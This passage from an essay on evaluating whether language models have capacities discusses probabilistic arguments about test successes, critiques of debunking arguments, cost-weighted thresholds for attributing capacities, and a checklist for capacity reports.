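2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A), so success counts if the feature is present.
3. P(H | not E, not A) < P(H | not A), so failure counts if the feature is absent.
4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E), so the feature makes the ability more likely after a success.

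Together they imply that a model that fails is more likely to have the ability than one that succeeds, or P(A | not E) > P(A | E). For example, suppose the probabilities that a model has the ability are as follows.

| | Model succeeds | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 80% | 60% |
| Feature absent | 30% | 10% |

Suppose also that the overall probability is 40%. The first condition keeps it at 40% after either result. The feature must then have a probability of 20% after a success (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40) and 60% after a failure (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40). An evaluator who followed the rule would therefore have to treat failing a language test as a sign that a system's words are connected to the world.

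A weaker rule would let success raise the probability of the ability by a small amount, ε. Rushing shows that

P(H | E) − P(H | not E) = ε / P(not E).

If the right-hand side is tiny, nearly the same problem arises again in most cases. If it isn't, P(not E) must be very small, so the evaluator must have expected the model to succeed. Rushing finds this implausible because it would mean that sophisticated behaviour is common.

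This is convincing against a blanket rule, but not against discounting a test with a known cue. The evaluator should expect a model to pass such a test whether or not it has the capacity. On the ordinary items in the earlier likelihood-ratio example, a pass raises the probability of the capacity only from 50% to 51%, and discounting the pass this heavily leads to no absurdity.

Rushing instead proposes considering several causal explanations of the behaviour, weighing each by its probability, and revising those probabilities when a model does something unexpected. Evaluators who write down rival explanations before a test already do part of this.

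### The limits of debunking

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two ways of arguing that language models lack mental states or capacities. One is to cite their failures on altered tasks, and the other is to cite how they are made or how they work, as in "it's only predicting the next word".

A failure on an altered task may have another cause. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in pieces, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters. People also make systematic errors without lacking the general ability. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the story is about Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with models that answer an altered riddle as if it were the original.

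The comparison shows that one error is weak evidence against a capacity, but it does less to explain systematic failures like BERT's on HANS. Grzankowski and colleagues also ask how new a test item must be to rule out memorisation, and which details of human thinking are part of a capacity. Critics often leave both questions unanswered.

Their reply to "it's only predicting the next word" is stronger. Predicting the word after "Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a reasoning task, so a model could learn to reason by learning to predict. The objection is also uninformative because it fits every output equally well. Explanations like the one Kam and colleagues found don't have this problem, because the theory that a model relies on "who is" predicts which questions it will get wrong.

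Grzankowski and colleagues end with what they call modest inflationism. They take people's readiness to attribute beliefs and desires to language models as evidence that can be overturned, but urge more caution about consciousness. This seems a weak starting point for testing capacities. Clever Hans's audience also readily attributed arithmetic to him, and fluent text may prompt such attributions whether or not they are correct.

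### What a wrong answer costs

Some of the dispute disappears once the question of what to believe is separated from the question of what to do. Let p be the probability that a model has a capacity. Acting as if it does makes sense when

p > cost of wrong attribution / (cost of wrong attribution + cost of wrong denial).

Two evaluators can agree on the evidence and reasonably act in opposite ways. Suppose the capacity is planning a cyberattack, and missing it would be 20 times as harmful as taking unnecessary precautions. Precautions are then worthwhile if the probability that the model has the capacity is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the capacity is reading X-rays, and trusting a model that lacks it would be 20 times as harmful as rejecting one that has it, trusting the model is worthwhile only if that probability is above 20/21, or about 95%.

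Rushing notes that false alarms could delay useful tools or distract from harms that models already cause. But an act produced by a shortcut can still be dangerous, as when a model breaks into a computer by following a memorised recipe. Knowing whether the model has a general capacity helps mainly to predict which other computers it could break into.

Setting a low threshold for precautions or a high one for trust is not evidence about whether a model has the capacity. Neither side has justified a general presumption about models. There is better support for a presumption about tests, that a high score should count for little until someone has checked the test for shortcut cues.

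### What a report should contain

A report that claims a capacity should give readers enough information to judge whether its authors made those checks. It should include:

- the exact models, their dates and settings, and any tools they could use;
- the tasks that the capacity should cover, and the results that would have counted against the claim;
- the rival explanations considered, with the result that each predicted;
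- scores with essential parts of the input removed, next to the full scores and the chance level;
- separate scores for conflict items and matched items;
- when the items were written, whether they were public, and how many are independent of one another;
- the instructions, practice and answer format given to people and to models, with the human error rate;
- any known source of the success in the training data or the network's internals, which Kam and colleagues wanted every claim about learning to include;
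- every test that the researchers ran, including those that found no shortcut or no capacity;
- the items and the models' answers, so that others can look for a cue that the researchers missed.
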